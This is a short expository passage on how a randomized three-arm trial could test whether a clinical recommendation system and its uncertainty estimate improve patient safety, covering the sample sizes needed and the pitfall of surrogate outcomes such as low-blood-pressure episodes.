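To learn whether the system makes patients safer, and whether its uncertainty estimate contributes, a hospital would have to randomly assign patients to three groups. Physicians would see no recommendations for the first group, recommendations without the uncertainty estimate for the second, and recommendations with it for the third. If 20 percent of patients die under ordinary care and the system lowers this to 18 percent, detecting the difference would take about 6,000 patients per group. Detecting the separate effect of the uncertainty estimate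 would probably take more, because both groups that receive recommendations would get most of the benefit. A smaller trial could count more common harms, such as episodes of dangerously low blood pressure, but a policy could reduce those episodes by giving more vasopressors without saving any lives.
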